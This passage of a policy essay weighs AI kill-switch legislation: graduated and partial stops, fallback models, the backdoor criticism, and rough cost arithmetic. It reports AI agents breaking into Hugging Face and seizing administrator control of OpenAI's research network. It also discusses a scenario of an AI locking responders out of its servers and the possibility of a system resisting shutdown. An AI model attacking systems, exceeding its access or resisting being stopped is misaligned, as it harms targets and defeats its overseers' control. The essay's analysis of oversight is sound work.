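Stopping the research model caused relatively little disruption because no hospital or business relied on it. A popular hosted model may be running millions of tasks at once, and no single way of stopping is safe for all of them.

Suppose one agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, while another on the same model is attacking a power company. The safest way to stop the first agent is to let it finish or undo its current step, as in a category 1 stop. The second should stop immediately. If the developer stops inference for the whole model, the attack stops, but the customer records may be split between two databases. A developer that can stop agents by account or by type of task can treat the two differently if it can tell them apart.

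The obvious fallback is an older version of the model, which customers already know how to use. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its older models stayed available. But an older model may share the newer one's problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product and also took part in the Hugging Face attack, so falling back to it from the research model would not obviously have been safe. (The agents in the tests had fewer safeguards than the version customers use, so the released product might well have behaved better.)

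Another company's model is less likely to have the same fault, but that company may not have the capacity to serve everyone who switches to it. If a company that handles 40 percent of all requests suddenly shuts down, the others' share rises from 60 percent to 100 percent, about 1.7 times their usual load. They would probably have to turn some customers away. Darren Guccione, the chief executive of the software company Keeper Security, expects smaller businesses to have the most trouble because they are more likely to depend on the same few models, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

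Hugging Face lost the use of hosted models in an emergency when their safeguards blocked its requests to analyze the attack, because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. The same fallback would help if a government order took a hosted model offline, but a complete shutdown of AI would harm defenders by taking away the fallback too.

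### Could a switch cause the disaster?

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI system has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the power grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The column dismisses such scenarios as science fiction and a bad basis for policy.

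The lockout is less far-fetched than the rest of the scenario. In July, agents gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's research network, although responders were still able to remove them. A switch that depends on the same servers and passwords as the model could fail when somebody needs it. This is a good reason to have another way to stop the model, such as a cloud company that can cut the power, but it doesn't show that a switch would make things worse.

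A switch could still cause a disaster in other ways. Officials might shut down a model that a power grid or a hospital depended on, or a criminal might get control of the switch and shut the model down. The Indian Express (2026) reports both concerns, warning that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt daily life and enable cyberattacks. A system that had learned to resist being switched off might also take harmful steps to prevent it.

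Whether these risks outweigh the benefits depends on how often a switch would help and how much a wrongful shutdown would cost. Nobody knows the real figures, but invented ones show what matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that an AI system causes $100 billion in damage, and that a switch would prevent a tenth of the damage because people usually use it late:

0.01 × $100 billion × 0.1 = $100 million a year

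If the switch also creates a 2 percent chance each year of a wrongful shutdown that costs $10 billion, wrongful shutdowns cost an average of $200 million a year, and the switch does more harm than good. If tested fallbacks reduce the cost of a wrongful shutdown to $2 billion, the average falls to $40 million a year and the switch becomes worth having. Faster detection would also help, because the switch would then prevent more of the damage.

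The Examiner's claim could be right in a country where essential services depend on one model and have no backup. But those services would also fail if the model's servers caught fire, so removing the switch would leave most of the danger of an outage in place. Adding backups would reduce that danger with or without a switch.

### Is a required switch a backdoor?

The CyberScoop commentary calls the AI Kill Switch Act an attempt to require a backdoor that attackers would try to exploit. It admits that the bill differs from the Clipper Chip in threatening the availability of AI systems rather than the confidentiality of calls.

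The developer of a hosted model already has most of the ability to stop the service. It can close customers' accounts, refuse to serve them, or stop running the model on its servers. A law requiring the developer to keep this ability does not by itself add a way around the system's protections. CyberScoop's complaint that American agents would "be shipped weak-by-design" doesn't fit hosted models very well, because the developer runs them itself instead of shipping them to customers.

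The requirement could still lead companies to build new functions. Bhargava told TechTarget that the functions the bill asks for would be costly to build and that existing technology doesn't necessarily have them. A company can easily cut off every customer, but disabling one capability in every product built on a model is harder. Companies would also need to protect each new control they build.

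The backdoor argument is much stronger if outsiders get a new way to stop the model, such as a direct electronic link from a government office, a system that carries out orders without a person checking them, or a remote stop in copies that customers run themselves. An attacker who broke into any of these could turn off a model without first breaking into the developer's ordinary controls. The House bill doesn't require a government link or unchecked shutdowns, but it would come closer to requiring a remote stop if officials applied the shutdown duty to customers' copies.

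A single control for everything is also more tempting to attackers than many small ones. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by building a stop control that cannot change the model or read users' data. The developer would also need a quick way to check that a government order was genuine, which was the purpose of the secret questions in the mobile-phone shutdown procedure.

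CyberScoop also argues that foreign governments won't want American AI agents with a remote kill switch, much as Nvidia argued about chips. But the June export order had already given those governments that reason to look for non-American suppliers.

### Slower, rehearsed and partial stops

Rep. Ted Lieu's office promotes graduated measures, which address some of these problems because a shutdown need not be the first step.

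Slowing a model down can give defenders more time to respond to an attack. In July, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If their model had run at a tenth of its speed, the same work could have taken up to 130 hours, or just over five days. The real delay would have been shorter, because the agents spent some of the original time waiting for other computers, but Hugging Face would still have had longer to respond. Ordinary customers would also get slower answers, but they would not lose the service entirely.

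A company can also practice stopping its systems. OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this goes as planned, a stop would take about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is easier to claim in hindsight, and the targets don't show how the system performs under pressure. Regular drills observed by people outside the company would be better evidence.

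OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. This would be a dead man's switch for a single test, and it would take some pressure off a tired employee who has to decide at three in the morning whether to stop it. The software could also stop harmless tests, but interrupting research usually does little damage.

Most organizations seem much less prepared. ITPro cites a survey in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the company behind the survey, sells security software and benefits from making the problem look large, so the figure may be too high.

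A partial stop can be worth having, even though critics are right that a switch would rarely stop every copy. OpenAI acted too late to protect Hugging Face but still ended a second intrusion, into its own network. Turning off a model at the largest cloud companies would leave private copies running, but their operators would have fewer machines and so could run fewer agents at once. A partial stop helps much less if a single copy could do the damage, for example by giving a terrorist instructions for a weapon.

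Adam Thierer told Reason that it is "very unlikely" the government could immediately use a law like this to deal with cyber intrusions. The July attack supports his view, because the company that owned the agents needed more than a week to identify them, and officials would probably have needed longer. OpenAI then began shutting the models down without an order. A government order would matter more if a company knew its model was causing harm and decided to keep it running.
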